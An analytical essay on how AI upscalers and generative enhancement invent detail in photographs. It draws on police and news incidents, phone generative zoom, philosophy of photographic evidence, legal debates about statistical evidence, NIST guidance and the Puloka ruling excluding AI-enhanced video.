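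The false logo did not affect the investigation, because police had already identified the guitar by its serial number. People noticed the error because the post also gave the price. If police had posted the same picture to find the owner of an unclaimed guitar, someone missing a Fender would have had a reason to ignore it, and probably nobody would have noticed the mistake.

Police policy requires staff to label generative AI output and name the tool, unless there is a clear operational reason not to. A label would have warned readers about the picture, but would not have identified the logo as the false part.

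*Police say they're assessing how to use emerging technology* (Pennington, 2026) reports that official documents show the force had already broken its own safeguards several times when using generative AI in investigations in 2024 and 2025. According to News Wire, police also stopped a trial of the transcription program Whisper in March 2025 because of misuse. They restarted it that September and acknowledged that switching it off had made staff more likely to use unapproved tools. Police have not said whether the person who altered the guitar photograph had completed the required training.

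Police had also warned the public about false pictures. In April 2026, a Facebook page posted an AI image of body bags at the scene of an alleged triple homicide in Hastings. Police and the online safety organisation Netsafe objected (Gower, 2026, *Police, Netsafe warn about AI photo of body bags at triple-homicide scene*). The guitar picture came from police themselves, whose photographs people have more reason to trust.

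### Sharper pictures of suspects and witnesses

On 10 September 2025 a gunman killed the right-wing activist Charlie Kirk at Utah Valley University. The FBI released a video and several pictures of a "person of interest". DW's *Fact check* (2025) counts six images from security cameras. Only one showed the face from the front, and in that image the person wore a cap and sunglasses.

Users of the social network X ran the FBI's pictures through its chatbot, Grok. The Washington County Sheriff's Office in Utah posted one sharp version on Facebook as a "much clearer image of the suspect". DW compared it with the FBI's picture and found a watch on a wrist that had been bare, a meaningless symbol on the cap, a distorted flag on the shirt and waxy skin. The sharp version also showed a person in black trousers behind the suspect, while the FBI's picture showed someone in a light shirt walking down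 the stairs in front of him.

Another X account posted a "high-resolution" video on 11 September. According to Lead Stories (2025), the person behind the account admitted making it with generative AI.

Police took a suspect into custody on 12 September, and his mugshot became public. Users compared it with the Grok picture and pointed to differences in the ears, mouth and facial structure as proof that the FBI had the wrong man. AAP's *Charlie Kirk shooting sparks wave of online falsehoods* traced a similar Facebook claim to AI-edited pictures. Gizmodo staff had expected such comparisons as soon as they saw people using Grok on the FBI's images.

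The comparison with the mugshot could not support the conclusion. Cooper and Farid describe the facial features in the enhanced picture as "almost entirely fabricated", so a mismatch may reflect only details Grok added. If the FBI's picture is compatible with the suspect, a picture computed from it can't be evidence that the man shown is someone else. DW's staff made another sharp version with ChatGPT, which showed how easy such pictures are to make.

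People made the same mistake with a picture of Ghislaine Maxwell, an associate of the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein. According to a magazine column by anlen and Cizek, *AI Enhancement Isn’t Assistance—It’s Reconstruction, And That Changes Everything*, someone upscaled a still from a video of her deposition, which a distant camera had recorded at low quality. Social media users compared the result with other photographs of Maxwell and claimed that differences in facial structure proved the woman in the video was someone else. The column does not name the upscaler and reports no credible evidence for the claim.

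Hany Farid, a specialist in image forensics, attributed the differences between the Kirk picture and the mugshot to a mixture of generated detail and optical distortion. Even a perfect upscaler would not remove the distortion. Things look smaller in proportion to their distance, so if a person's ears are 12 centimetres further from the camera than the tip of the nose, a camera half a metre from the nose exaggerates the nose's size relative to the ears by 24 percent. At five metres, the exaggeration is only about 2 percent. DW attributes all the differences that users saw to AI, but some would probably have appeared in a genuine close-up too.

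Gizmodo describes an earlier example from the 2022 Academy Awards, where the actor Will Smith slapped the comedian Chris Rock. Viewers enlarged pixelated screenshots of the broadcast with upscalers, which added what looked like a prosthetic to Rock's face. Some people concluded that he had worn a protective pad and that the two men had planned the slap.

An upscaler can also change what a person appears to be holding. In January 2026, an enhanced still from blurry bystander footage of a shooting in Minneapolis spread widely. According to anlen and Cizek, it led some viewers to believe that Alex Pretti was holding a gun, although the object was a phone. The still also had distorted limbs, which could have warned viewers that AI had altered it, but a better generator might have drawn the limbs correctly and still made the phone look like a gun.

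Eric Yang, who runs Topaz Labs, whose upscalers are popular with documentary filmmakers, told anlen and Cizek that enhancement synthesises detail and does not "find" it. He also urged caution with forensic material. The column goes further and says that no pixel generated by AI is recovered. That is too broad, because some measurements leave only one possibility for the missing detail, but it is a sensible assumption about a distant face or a small dark object in someone's hand.

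### Removing a mask and adding a badge

In early 2026 a masked agent of US Immigration and Customs Enforcement shot and killed a civilian in Minnesota. Social media users asked Grok to remove the mask from a picture of the agent, then wrongly identified him as Steve Grove, the publisher of the *Minnesota Star Tribune*. Grove had to publish a denial.

Cooper and Farid attribute the misidentification to the unmasked image, but they do not explain how users connected the face to Grove's name. In the Kirk case, a blurred recording of the mouth and chin could at least have constrained Grok's output, but here the mask hid both. The case prompted Cooper and Farid to run the mask-removal tests described earlier.

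General AI editing can damage parts of a photograph that the user didn't mean to change. On 29 June 2025, the police department of Westbrook, Maine, posted a picture of drugs and equipment from a house raid. An officer had asked ChatGPT to add a police badge, according to The Star's *US police say they mistakenly posted AI-generated drug seizure photo on Facebook* (2025). ChatGPT also garbled the writing on the packaging and hid or removed some of the items.

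Hundreds of people commented. The department's leaders assumed that the real packaging carried gibberish, as drug packaging often does, Police1 reports. They discovered the changes when the officer showed them the original, which had English writing. Nobody in the department had known that ChatGPT could alter a picture in this way, and the department decided to stop using AI for social media posts. The officer had not asked for sharpening, so this is not an upscaling error, but people who ask a chatbot to sharpen a photograph take the same risk.

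Labelling a picture as AI-made does not necessarily reassure people. In June 2026 Vancouver police posted a picture, labelled "made with AI", of seized cash and drugs. It drew a backlash, and police deleted and replaced it (Steacy, 2026, *Vancouver police explain ‘made with AI’ image of seized drugs, cash*). The label could describe either a picture in which AI invented the drugs or one in which it only adjusted the lighting.

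### A reporter's sharpened photograph

On 3 November 2026, Olivia Reingold, a reporter for the American news site The Free Press, attended Abdul El-Sayed's election-night event in Michigan. He had just won a US Senate seat there. Reingold posted a photograph of a woman's accessories and listed designer goods she had seen at the event, including Valentino heels and a Chanel bag. The list implied that El-Sayed's supporters were rich. *Vanity Fair* pointed out that the bag and shoes in the picture had details that the real designs lack.

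Reingold replied that she had used ChatGPT to "brighten and sharpen" the photograph. She argued that the observation held because the photograph still showed a real woman with the same shoes and bag.

In The A.V. Club's *Free Press journalist unashamedly admits she "sharpened" anti-El-Sayed photo with ChatGPT* (2026), William Hughes objected that many editing tools improve a picture without adding information, whereas ChatGPT had made up details. He thought it fair to call those details lies. He also wrote that Reingold had admitted the picture did not show a real person from Michigan. This overstates her admission, since she insisted that the woman and the items were real.

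Her defence may well be true. She was in the room, and a wrong detail in an AI picture doesn't show that the real bag was not a Chanel. But readers have to rely on her word, because ChatGPT changed the small details they would check in the published picture to tell a Chanel bag from a lookalike. The original photograph, however dark, would have supported her claim better.

### Why news cases give no error rate

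Suppose journalists report one in ten of the false details that somebody notices and never report a correct picture. If people notice errors in 100 enhanced pictures, ten stories appear, whether people enhanced 1,000 pictures or a million. The rate of noticed errors is 10 percent in the first case and 0.01 percent in the second, and a reader of the ten stories cannot tell which is closer to the truth.

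Unnoticed errors bias the evidence in the other direction. People spotted the error in Auckland because of the price, and the one in Westbrook because of the garbled writing. Reingold's critics could spot the errors because they knew what the real products looked like. With a plausible but wrong face from a security camera, people may have no such clue, so news reports probably contain too many obvious errors and too few convincing ones.

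### Generative zoom in phones

Some phones now generate detail as part of taking a photograph. Google introduced this in August 2025 on the Pixel 10 Pro as Pro Res Zoom, which reaches 100 times magnification. PhoneArena noted that Google later changed the name in its camera app, and Google now calls the feature Pro Zoom. It reaches 120 times magnification on the Pixel 11 Pro, released in 2026.

Up to 30x zoom, the Pixel merges a burst of frames, as earlier models did, according to Google's *How Pixel’s AI Zoom Delivers Clear Photos From Far Away*. Beyond 30x, it still captures several frames, but generative AI then rebuilds the distant image "with new, detail-rich pixels".

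Google's *See Pixel 10 Pro's new zoom tech in action* (2026) describes the program as a single-step diffusion model that runs on the phone. The model uses the shapes and colours in the photograph, fills in missing information, and extrapolates details that the sensor "couldn't physically capture". Google's *Get unbelievable photos from incredible distances with Pro Zoom* tells buyers that the feature "isn't just about enhancing photos anymore; it's about intelligently creating them".

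The Pixel 10 Pro's lens specifications show how much the phone has to create. Its telephoto camera magnifies five times and has 48 million pixels. A photograph at 100 times covers a twentieth of the width and height of that camera's view, so it uses 1/400 of the sensor, or about 120,000 pixels. If the finished picture has 12 million pixels, the program must produce 100 for each one it gets from the sensor. Merging frames supplies some of the difference, but the earlier Pixel experiments showed that its benefit ends at about twice the resolution.

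*The newest Pixels put generative AI right inside the camera*, an account of an early demonstration, explains that if the phone detects a person, it applies Google's diffusion model only to the rest of the image. This precaution is sensible, because Android Authority got eight slightly different faces when it used the same algorithm to enlarge one low-resolution face eight separate times.

The exception makes the feature less useful for many pictures people want to take. Google recommends it for school plays and concerts, where the subjects are people. In photographs by another tester at Android Authority, people kept their original rough detail and looked like stickers against the smooth generated background. Tom's Guide's *I captured these 100x Pro Res Zoom photos* still praises the added detail in a set of photographs that include a woman. The improvement may be in her surroundings, or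 the phone may have failed to detect her. Google's description of the Pixel 11 Pro version does not mention the exception.

Results for other subjects vary. Android Authority singled out a sharp cityscape as a success, but an early 100x sample showed a passenger jet with super-thin wings and a detached engine, which the site compared to a young child's drawing. Google considers the feature best suited to wildlife, landmarks and landscapes. Almost 85 percent of respondents to an Android Authority reader poll wanted at least some improvement, but they were judging a few published samples, mostly by appearance, so the poll measures first impressions, not accuracy. After a week with the Pixel 11 Pro, Bhutani (2026), in *The Pixel 11 Pro's 120x zoom is ridiculous*, found the extreme zoom surprisingly useful but warned of "glaring caveats".

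Many owners did not know how the feature worked. During a partial lunar eclipse in August 2026, they photographed the Moon with the new phones and posted the pictures on Reddit as proof of how good the cameras were. Other users mocked them for days, Droid Life reports, and one parody was captioned "No ai used". The episode resembles the earlier dispute over Samsung's Moon pictures, except that Google had openly advertised its use of generative AI.

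Droid Life also reported successes, which seldom become news. It judged that in most of the samples it had published from the Pixel 10 Pro, the AI had only cleaned up the picture and had not invented its contents. This judgement was informal and doesn't rule out small false details, but the site had no reason to flatter the feature, since it leans towards the view that the results are not real photographs.

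Lynch and Hanna (2025), in *How Pixel and Android are bringing a new level of trust*, announced that every photograph from the camera app on Google's Pixel 10 would carry Content Credentials, a record of a file's origin that follows the C2PA standard. According to IPTC, which maintains metadata standards for the news industry, the record describes an ordinary photograph as "computational capture", a term that covers merging several frames. If someone has edited the picture with the phone's AI tools, the record contains "Edited using Generative AI" instead. Pictures from the generative zoom carry the label "edited with AI tools", according to a second copy of the demonstration report.

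This is roughly the distinction between extra measurements and a learned prior, so the label is informative. But it applies to the whole picture and doesn't show which parts the AI generated. When IPTC described the system, only C2PA-compatible programs could read the label, because Google had not added the information to the ordinary photo metadata. A screenshot is a new file, so someone who sees a screenshot of the picture on Reddit does not get the original's record.

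The phone also saves the version from before the AI processing alongside the enhanced one. The earlier version is more useful than the label to anyone who needs to know what the camera recorded. One Pixel 10 Pro owner posted both versions of an eclipse photograph, so others could see how much the phone had added.

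## What a generated detail is evidence of

A photograph can serve as evidence because it would have looked different if the scene had been different. If a woman had smiled at the camera instead of frowning, her photograph would show a smile, whatever the photographer believed about her mood. In *Transparent Pictures*, Walton (1984) argues from this dependence on the scene that anyone who looks at a photograph of a dead relative literally sees the relative. His claim has convinced few philosophers, but we can use the same dependence to test any detail in an upscaled picture, by asking whether the detail would have come out differently if that part of the scene had been different.

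### The dependence test

On the four-pixel strip, the output 1100 passes the test because any other strip would have given the upscaler different camera readings. The output 0110 passes only in part, because it would have changed if both pixels of a pair had been bright, but not if the real strip had been 1001. The bright middle therefore fails the test, even when the middle of the real strip is bright.

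Walton separates photographs from paintings by whether the picture was made mechanically, without depending on someone's beliefs about the subject. An upscaler also works mechanically and has no such beliefs, so his test doesn't help here. Catharine Abell, another philosopher of pictures, points out that someone drawing a mountain can copy the one in view or use a stock formula for mountains. In the second case, the drawing's features need not depend on that mountain. An upscaler does both in the same picture, and nothing in the picture shows where it switches between them.

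Cohen and Meskin, in *On The Epistemic Value of Photographs*, reject the idea that we literally see people in photographs, but they keep the idea that a photograph depends on what it shows, and they state this dependence in terms of probability. A working thermometer carries information about its room because the room is much more likely to be at 72 degrees when the thermometer reads 72 than when it doesn't. It carries no information about a room in another house, even if that room is also at 72 degrees.

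Cohen and Meskin explain why people trust photographs more than equally accurate paintings. Viewers decide what type of picture they are looking at, then rely on what they believe about that type. An upscaled picture looks like a photograph, so viewers trust its invented details as they would trust the details in a photograph. Cohen and Meskin argue that this trust depends on the history of photography and on human psychology, and could have been different. If cameras add invented detail often enough, people may start to doubt the fine detail in every photograph, including detail that the lens recorded.

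Dretske (1983), in *Précis of Knowledge and the Flow of Information*, sets a stricter standard. A signal r carries the information that a source s has the feature F only if

P(s is F | r, k) = 1 and P(s is F | k) < 1

where k is what the receiver already knows about the possibilities. A high probability is not enough. If a bag holds 94 red balls and 6 white ones, someone who draws a ball without looking does not know that it is red. Lower thresholds also cause trouble when there are many claims. Suppose 90 percent were enough, and an upscaled picture had 100 independent details, each 91 percent likely to be right. The picture would then carry the information that each detail was true, although the chance that all of them were true would be about 1 in 12,500.

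The k in the definition allows for recovered detail. In Dretske's chess example, a player who learns that a knight is not on one square can work out where it is if they know that other pieces occupy every other square it could have moved to. Similarly, the measurement (1/2, 1/2) carries the information that the middle is bright for someone who knows that the strip shows a single bar. They must know this rather than assume it, and Dretske excludes regularities that hold by accident. The layout of number plates is not accidental, because the authorities require it. But if every stone wall in a training collection happens to have moss on it, we can't be certain that the next wall will.

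Almost no fine detail in a noisy photograph has a probability of 1. Suppes, in *Probability and information*, thinks Dretske was mistaken to require a probability of 1, though he does not think the mistake is fatal to Dretske's theory. For photographs, at least, we need a measure that allows for degrees.

### A likelihood ratio of 1

The likelihood ratio is such a measure. It compares how probable the evidence is under each of two hypotheses, and Bayes' rule uses it to update the odds:

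odds afterwards = odds beforehand × P(evidence | first scene) / P(evidence | second scene)

Evidence that is ten times as probable in the first scene as in the second turns even odds into 10 to 1 in favor of the first, while evidence that is equally probable in both leaves the odds unchanged.

The scenes 0110 and 1001 give the camera the same two greys. The upscaler receives nothing else, so it is equally likely to output 0110 in both cases. An adversarial upscaler may do so every time and a diffusion upscaler in a quarter of its runs, but the ratio is 1 for both. If the camera is noisy, two scenes x₁ and x₂ may lead to different measurements, but once the viewer has the measurement y, any output z satisfies

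P(z | x₁, y) = P(z | x₂, y) = P(z | y)

So the sharpened picture should not move anyone who has already taken full account of the small one and knows which scenes are common.

The upscaled picture can inform people who have not seen the small picture or can't make sense of it. Someone who sees only the output 0110 can rule out 1100 as the original, because this upscaler would have reproduced 1100 exactly. But an output's likelihood ratio is a weighted average of the likelihood ratios of the measurements that could have produced it, so the output is never stronger evidence than the strongest of those measurements.

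Viewers can also learn from an output which scenes are common. Suppose that only 0110 and 1001 fit the measurement, and that one is nine times as common as the other, but a viewer doesn't know which. An upscaler trained on the true proportions always draws the more common one. When it draws 0110, the viewer should move from even odds to 9 to 1 in favor of 0110. Like the training set, the output provides information about strips in general, and a sentence in the manual saying which strip is more common would have been just as informative.

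### Counting the prior twice

Another viewer already knows that 0110 is nine times as common as 1001, so this viewer starts with odds of 9 to 1 for 0110 and should keep them after seeing the sharpened bar. If the viewer instead treats the bar as a new measurement that favors 0110 by 10 to 1, the odds become 90 to 1, because the prior is counted twice, once in the viewer's expectations and once in the picture.

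The viewer's confidence has gone from 90 to 98.9 percent. Among 1,000 such strips, the viewer would expect about 11 errors but make 100. Running more programs makes the overconfidence worse. If three upscalers all draw the bar and the viewer counts each as 10-to-1 evidence, the odds reach 9,000 to 1, but the viewer still makes 100 errors.

The sharpened picture can also outweigh real evidence. Suppose a witness whose word is worth 10 to 1 says the middle of the strip was dark. Combined with the prior, this gives odds of 9 to 10 that the middle was bright, so the viewer should be close to undecided. A viewer who again counts the bar as worth 10 to 1 ends at 9 to 1 for bright and dismisses a witness who saw the strip.

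Investigators can easily mistake an upscaler's assumptions for evidence, because nobody lists those assumptions. A detective may suspect that a blurred car is a certain model because that model is common in the area. If the upscaler then draws that model because it was common in the training photographs, the detective may take the upscaled image as independent confirmation.

### Red cabs and blue buses

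Philosophers of law have long debated a similar gap between probability and evidence. In *Liability and Individualized Evidence*, Thomson (1986) imagines that a weaving cab forces a Mrs Smith into a parked car late at night. She can see that it is a cab, but not its colour. Six out of ten cabs in town that night are red and belong to Red Cab, and the others are green. The probability that a Red Cab driver caused the accident is therefore 60 percent, and a civil claim needs only to be more probable than not. Yet most people feel uncomfortable about making the company pay.

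Thomson suspects that a causal connection is missing. Mrs Smith believes she saw a cab, and if it was a cab, that would explain her belief. Its colour would explain nothing in her account, because a green cab would have looked the same to her. In Thomson's terms, she has individualized evidence of a cab but none of a red cab.

Suppose an artist paints the accident from Mrs Smith's description and makes the cab red because 60 percent of the cabs in town are red. The colour is still 60 percent likely to be right, but someone looking at the painting would think a witness had seen a red cab. Viewers of an upscaled picture can likewise mistake a detail the model guessed for one the camera recorded.

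The discomfort remains even when the probability is higher. In another of Thomson's cases, two men independently shoot at a third, one with 95 pellets and the other with 5, and a single pellet kills him. It is 95 percent probable that the first man fired it, but convicting him of murder on that basis still seems wrong. Numerical evidence can avoid this problem. Thomson argues that hiring figures can be individualized evidence of discrimination, because an employer's intention to discriminate would explain both the figures and a particular applicant's rejection.

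Enoch, Spectre and Fisher (2012), in *Statistical Evidence, Sensitivity, and the Legal Value of Knowledge*, compare two cases with equal probabilities. In one, a witness who is about 70 percent reliable says that a bus from the Blue Bus Company caused an accident. In the other, the only evidence is that the company owns about 70 percent of the buses in the area. Most people consider the second kind of evidence worse. The paper explains this by a property called Sensitivity. A belief is sensitive if the person would most probably not have held it had it been false. If the bus had belonged to another company, the witness would probably have said so, but the market share would have been the same.

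The two kinds of evidence also differ when we combine them. Suppose Blue Bus owns 70 percent of the buses, and a witness who identifies either company's buses correctly 70 percent of the time says the bus was blue. The odds that it was blue are 7/3 × 7/3, or about 5.4 to 1, so the probability rises from 70 to 84 percent. If we replace the witness with an upscaler that colours every grey bus blue because most buses are blue, the probability stays at 70 percent.

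Enoch and colleagues point out that when a reliable witness names the wrong company, people look for an explanation, such as poor light. If people rely on market share and get the company wrong, there is nothing to explain, because other companies were always going to cause some of the accidents. An upscaler makes this second kind of error when it draws a common logo in place of a rare one that fits the measurement equally well, so looking for a fault in the program will not reveal one.

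Ross notes many competing explanations of why bare statistics seem inadequate, and none is generally agreed on. Michael Pardo prefers one based on Safety, which roughly means that the belief could not easily have been false. In *Sensitivity, safety, and the law* (2019), Enoch and Spectre defend their own account against his. The choice between these accounts matters little for the strip. If a tenth of the ambiguous strips are 1001, the belief that the middle is bright is insensitive and could easily have been false.

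### When a good guess is enough

The second position is that a well-founded prior is a form of knowledge and that ignoring it would be foolish. Someone who has to name an ambiguous strip, and knows that nine in ten are 0110, should say 0110. Enoch and colleagues give the example of a deli whose questionable record is a good reason to avoid its sandwiches, even without evidence about today's.

They also ask which of two criminal courts people would choose for their own children. System A convicts only on evidence that meets the philosophers' standard, while System B is less strict but convicts fewer innocent people. They call a preference for System A "an objectionable kind of epistemological fetishism", and *Does Legal Epistemology Rest on a Mistake?* returns to this charge. Their own suspicion of bare statistics rests on a practical concern about incentives. If market share alone decides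 who pays, a bus company saves no money by driving carefully.

If upscaled pictures lead people to make fewer errors, people should use them, even though they contain generated detail. But accuracy can come from the measurement or from the prior. The neural network that read degraded number plates better than people did must have used information in the small picture, because there are far too many possible plates to guess. An upscaler that draws every ambiguous strip as 0110 uses no information about which strip it has, yet it is right 90 percent of the time if 90 percent of those strips were originally 0110.

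Suppose a second program receives a faint extra signal and identifies each kind of strip correctly 90 percent of the time. On 1,000 ambiguous strips, the two programs make the same number of errors:

| Program | Errors on 900 strips that are 0110 | Errors on 100 strips that are 1001 | Total errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Draws 0110 every time | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| Reads a signal that is right 90 percent of the time | 90 | 10 | 100 |

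The first program is wrong about every unusual strip. Enoch and colleagues discuss a starker example, in which 1,000 people attend a stadium event but only ten bought tickets. A court that convicted everyone of gatecrashing would be right in 99 percent of cases but wrong about all ten ticket holders. For the same reason, an upscaler that draws typical faces can score well on average and still get the least typical faces wrong.

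The second program's output also gives the viewer new information. An output of 0110 raises the odds from 9:1 to 81:1, and an output of 1001 lowers them to 1:1. Unlike the first program, the second can therefore alert the viewer that more evidence is needed.

A prior also has to suit the case at hand. Suppose a factory produces 0110 nine times as often as 1001, and a machine sends suspicious strips to an inspector. If the machine is nine times as likely to flag a 1001 as a 0110, the inspector receives equal numbers of each, but an upscaler trained on the factory's ordinary output will still draw 0110 every time. Investigators face a similar difficulty, since they often study a picture because something unusual happened.

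Even with a suitable prior, a sharp picture is a poor way to report a probability. Dretske points out that you can state that a cup has coffee in it without saying how much, but a photograph of the coffee has to show roughly how much there is. Likewise, a sharp strip has to show either 0110 or 1001, so it can't show that one has a 90 percent chance and the other 10 percent. A list of candidates with their probabilities, such as a plate-reading network can give, keeps the benefit of the prior and shows how much doubt remains.

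### Detail that is true but not seen

Some generated details are true, and not by luck. In *Generative AI and photographic transparency*, Magnus (2023) asked an image generator for a picture of Abraham Lincoln in a funny hat. The result looked like Lincoln with a pom pom on the back of his head. There is no evidence that he ever wore one, but Magnus argues that the face depends on how Lincoln actually looked. If Lincoln had lost his nose as a boy, the photographs in the training set would show this, and the generated face probably would too.

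The same reasoning applies to the craters that Samsung phones may add to the Moon, and to an upscaler that has learned from many photographs of a celebrity. The nose it draws depends on the celebrity's nose, so it passes a dependence test about what the celebrity looks like, but it fails one about the occasion. If the man in front of the camera had been a lookalike, or if the celebrity had broken his nose the day before, the output might have been the same. The sharp nose is therefore evidence of what the celebrity usually looks like, whereas an investigator normally wants to know who was there and what state he was in.

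Finally, Magnus uses a criterion of Walton's to distinguish generated pictures from photographs by the kinds of mistakes people can make about them. Someone looking at a house, or at a photograph of it, may mistake it for a barn, while someone reading a description may mistake the word "house" for "hearse". Image generators are open to both kinds of error. When Magnus misspelled the name as "Ehbruham Lynkon" in a prompt, the picture no longer looked much like Lincoln.

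This criterion catches upscalers such as SeeSR, which use word tags to guide the details they generate. It misses SR3, which uses no text and mainly confuses things that look alike when small, even though SR3's details can also be invented. The dependence test works better here because it applies however the upscaler produced a detail.

### Every camera makes assumptions

The third position is that all images rest on assumptions, so no sharp line separates a photograph from a generated picture. An ordinary camera estimates two-thirds of its colour values from neighbouring pixels. Human vision fills in the blind spot, a small area of each eye that has no light receptors. *Ethics of computational photography*, a textbook section, says computation "widens a gap that was always there" and finds no clear line between enhancement and deception.

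Ordinary cameras and human eyes also fill in missing information, but the dependence test applies to individual details, not to whole devices. If a red bus had been green, an ordinary camera would have shown a green bus, so the colour of the bus passes the test. A red speck that covers only one green-sensitive pixel may come out in the wrong colour or disappear, so its colour can fail. The eye's blind spot can also hide a small object, but a person can see it by moving their eyes, which takes a new measurement.

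In *Factive Pictorial Experience*, Hopkins distinguishes selecting information from adding it. Someone developing a film can bring out detail in the shadows and sacrifice detail in the sunlit areas, but the film had recorded both. A courtroom artist, by contrast, can mistake a woman for a man and draw a man. Film photographs can also mislead, for example through overexposure or camera shake, but Hopkins treats these as failures of a process that gets things right when every part works as it should. A generative upscaler can turn 1001 into 0110 without any part malfunctioning.

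Taken literally, the rule that no stage may add information would exclude almost every digital colour photograph. It is more useful to ask how much each step adds. *Addressing Image Authenticity When Cameras Use Generative AI* (Masud, Punnappurath and colleagues, 2026) treats a phone's early processing steps as mostly accurate recovery of the signal, and AI zoom and AI night photography as the steps most likely to change what a picture means. In one of its examples, AI zoom turned an R on a number plate into an A and an M into an N, and made an 8 look like a B. In another, brightening a dark photograph made a QR code unreadable, destroying information that the darker version still contained.

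One proposed remedy is to let users undo the AI step. When the phone takes a picture, it adjusts a small neural network to predict the difference between the versions before and after that step. It stores the network in the image file, using 180 kilobytes, so that users can later subtract the predicted difference. In tests on ordinary photographs, text and dark scenes, the recovered images had a peak signal-to-noise ratio of 31 to 36 decibels when compared with the versions before the AI step, or a typical error of about four to seven brightness levels out of 256.

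For the ordinary photographs, however, the "authentic" version was the output of a regression upscaler, which can also add detail from its prior, such as the bright band on the strip. In that test, the method therefore gave users back a picture with less generated detail, but not what a sensor had recorded.

Dependence comes in degrees, so it makes sense to measure it. To test how strongly a sharp 8 from an upscaler indicates a true 8, someone could collect many clear photographs of plates with an 8 in one position and as many with a B there, shrink and blur them as the real camera does, and then upscale them. Suppose the upscaler draws an 8 for 90 percent of the true 8s and for 60 percent of the true Bs. The likelihood ratio of a sharp 8 is then 0.9/0.6 = 1.5. If an 8 and a B were equally likely beforehand, seeing a sharp 8 raises the probability of a true 8 from 50 percent to only 60 percent.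 Another upscaler might draw an 8 for 90 percent of the 8s and 1 percent of the Bs, giving a ratio of 90. A test that used only plates with an 8 would rate the two upscalers as equally good.

This ratio is for someone who uses the output instead of the small picture. Multiplying it by the viewer's own reading of the small picture would count the same measurement twice. The ratio applies only to plates and conditions like those in the test.

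Research on detecting altered images is also moving away from a single verdict of real or fake. *Beyond Real or Fake* (2026) proposes assessing the camera's traces separately from the scene's content. A portrait restyled by an enhancement program may have lost the camera's traces but still show the right person. Inserting one object into a news photograph may change its meaning while leaving those traces intact everywhere else.

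### Games, decoration and memories

It hardly matters whether an upscaler generated a detail if nobody will draw a conclusion from it, as with a decorative poster or a streamed film. Most video games don't show a real scene, so a generated scratch on a wall can't be false in the way a generated logo in an image of a stolen guitar can. Masud and colleagues likewise describe most of the detail that phones now generate as benign, because sharper edges and textures rarely change what a picture means.

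Family photographs are a less clear case. The title of *I'm happy even though it's not real* (2026), a paper on AI photo editing as a way of remembering, describes one reasonable attitude to them. People who knew a grandmother can enjoy a sharpened portrait and still remember that her mouth was a little different. But the paper also cites work on photographs that create false memories. And people who never met her have no memory of her to check the portrait against, so they will take it as evidence of what she looked like, even if the person who sharpened it only wanted a nicer picture.

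## What courts and forensic bodies accept

When police use facial recognition, a program compares a picture of an unknown person with a database of known faces and returns a list of candidates with similarity scores. An examiner then decides whether one of the candidates is the person in the picture. In January 2026, the US standards institute NIST posted a reference document on its website titled *Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence tools for Image Processing for Facial Recognition*. It allows users to search with an AI-processed picture, but only "with extreme caution", and requires them to judge any possible match using the original picture.

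The document lists several risks. A face restorer may distort the features in a badly damaged picture enough for anyone to notice. In other cases it produces a photorealistic face with details that are not the subject's, and its training data may affect the apparent age or race. A database search with such a face can also return high-scoring matches to strangers who happen to look like it.

In one example, a search with a security-camera picture found the right person's police photograph, but with a low score. After software enlarged and deblurred the picture, the right person was no longer on the list of results. The software had changed the shape of the mouth and added detail and colour around the mouth and eyes. This is a single case, and some of the experiments described earlier found that upscaling very small faces made searches more successful. NIST accepts that processing may bring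 the right person onto the list. An examiner who searches with both versions can gain any new matches without losing those that the original finds.

However, an innocent stranger on the longer list may well fit the blurred picture too, because the extra candidates resemble a face that the program made to fit it. Judging the match on the original stops the examiner from counting generated detail as evidence, but it can't make a poor original more informative. People who compare small faces also stay confident even when they are guessing. If the original is too poor to exclude the stranger, the examiner has to report that the comparison is inconclusive.

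### State of Washington v. Puloka

The best-known ruling on AI-enhanced video concerns footage that a defendant wanted the jury to see. Joshua Puloka shot and killed three people at a bar in Des Moines, Washington, and prosecutors charged him with murder. According to Quimbee's *State v. Puloka*, he argued that he had tried to calm a fight before firing in self-defence, and that he had killed two bystanders by accident. A witness had recorded about ten seconds of blurry video on an iPhone and shared it on Snapchat.

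KING 5's *Judge blocks use of AI-enhanced video in Des Moines sports bar* reports that Brian Racherbaeumer, an expert for the defence, enhanced seven videos, including this one. He had worked as a videographer and filmmaker since 1993 but had no forensic training. He used an upscaler from Topaz Labs, then processed the result in Adobe Premiere Pro. According to CasebriefsCo's *State v. Puloka*, he testified that he did not know what videos Topaz had used to train the program or whether it used generative AI, and he agreed that its algorithms were opaque and proprietary.

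Grant Fredericks, a certified forensic video analyst, testified for the prosecution. He said that the program's output had about sixteen times as many pixels as the original, a fourfold enlargement in each dimension, and that objects had changed shape and colour.

Fredericks also objected that the program had removed traces of compression. Compressed video stores some frames whole and builds others from parts of neighbouring frames, so part of a frame may show a slightly different moment. An analyst can tell from the original file which frames are which, but Fredericks said the enhanced copy made this impossible. Losing that information could matter as much as a false detail in a dispute over who moved first in a ten-second video.

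Washington courts apply the Frye test, which admits a novel scientific technique only if the relevant scientific community generally accepts it. Duane Morris' *Artificial . . . evidence?* explains that filmmakers use Topaz software widely, but a Washington judge who ruled against admitting AI-enhanced video decided that the relevant community was forensic video analysts. Those analysts had not peer-reviewed the tool, could not reproduce its results and did not generally accept it, according to Expert Witness Profiler's *Washington Court Rules Against Admitting AI-Enhanced Video as Evidence*.

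The video also failed two of the state's rules of evidence. ER 702 requires expert evidence to be reliable and to help the jury. ER 403 lets a judge exclude evidence if the danger of unfair prejudice substantially outweighs its value as proof. (Greenberg Traurig's *Washington Court Rejects Novel Use of AI-Enhanced Video in Trial* states this rule backwards.) The judge found that the video used opaque methods to show the AI model's estimate of what should be there instead of what had happened. He feared "a confusion of the issues and a muddling of eyewitness testimony" (quoted in SiliconANGLE's *US judge rules video evidence enhanced by AI is not admissible*, 2024) and expected a long trial within a trial about how the program worked.

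After the ruling, another defence expert for Puloka could still base his testimony on the original video. Topaz Labs itself strongly recommends against using its AI for forensic or legal work.

Peer review, reproducibility and general acceptance are only indirect signs of accuracy. An upscaler that draws 0110 for every pair of equal greys is perfectly reproducible, but it is wrong whenever the strip is 1001. A measured error rate on similar footage would test accuracy more directly. Without one, a judge has to rely mostly on the indirect signs, and Racherbaeumer could not explain the program he had used.

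Puloka is a trial-court ruling, so it does not bind other courts. Newman (2024), in *Court Excludes AI-Enhanced Videos from Trial Evidence*, reports that leaders of the American Bar Association's litigation section supported the ruling but expected courts to accept similar technology eventually. The Frye test allows for this because it depends on acceptance by the forensic community, which can change.

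### Zooming in at the Rittenhouse trial

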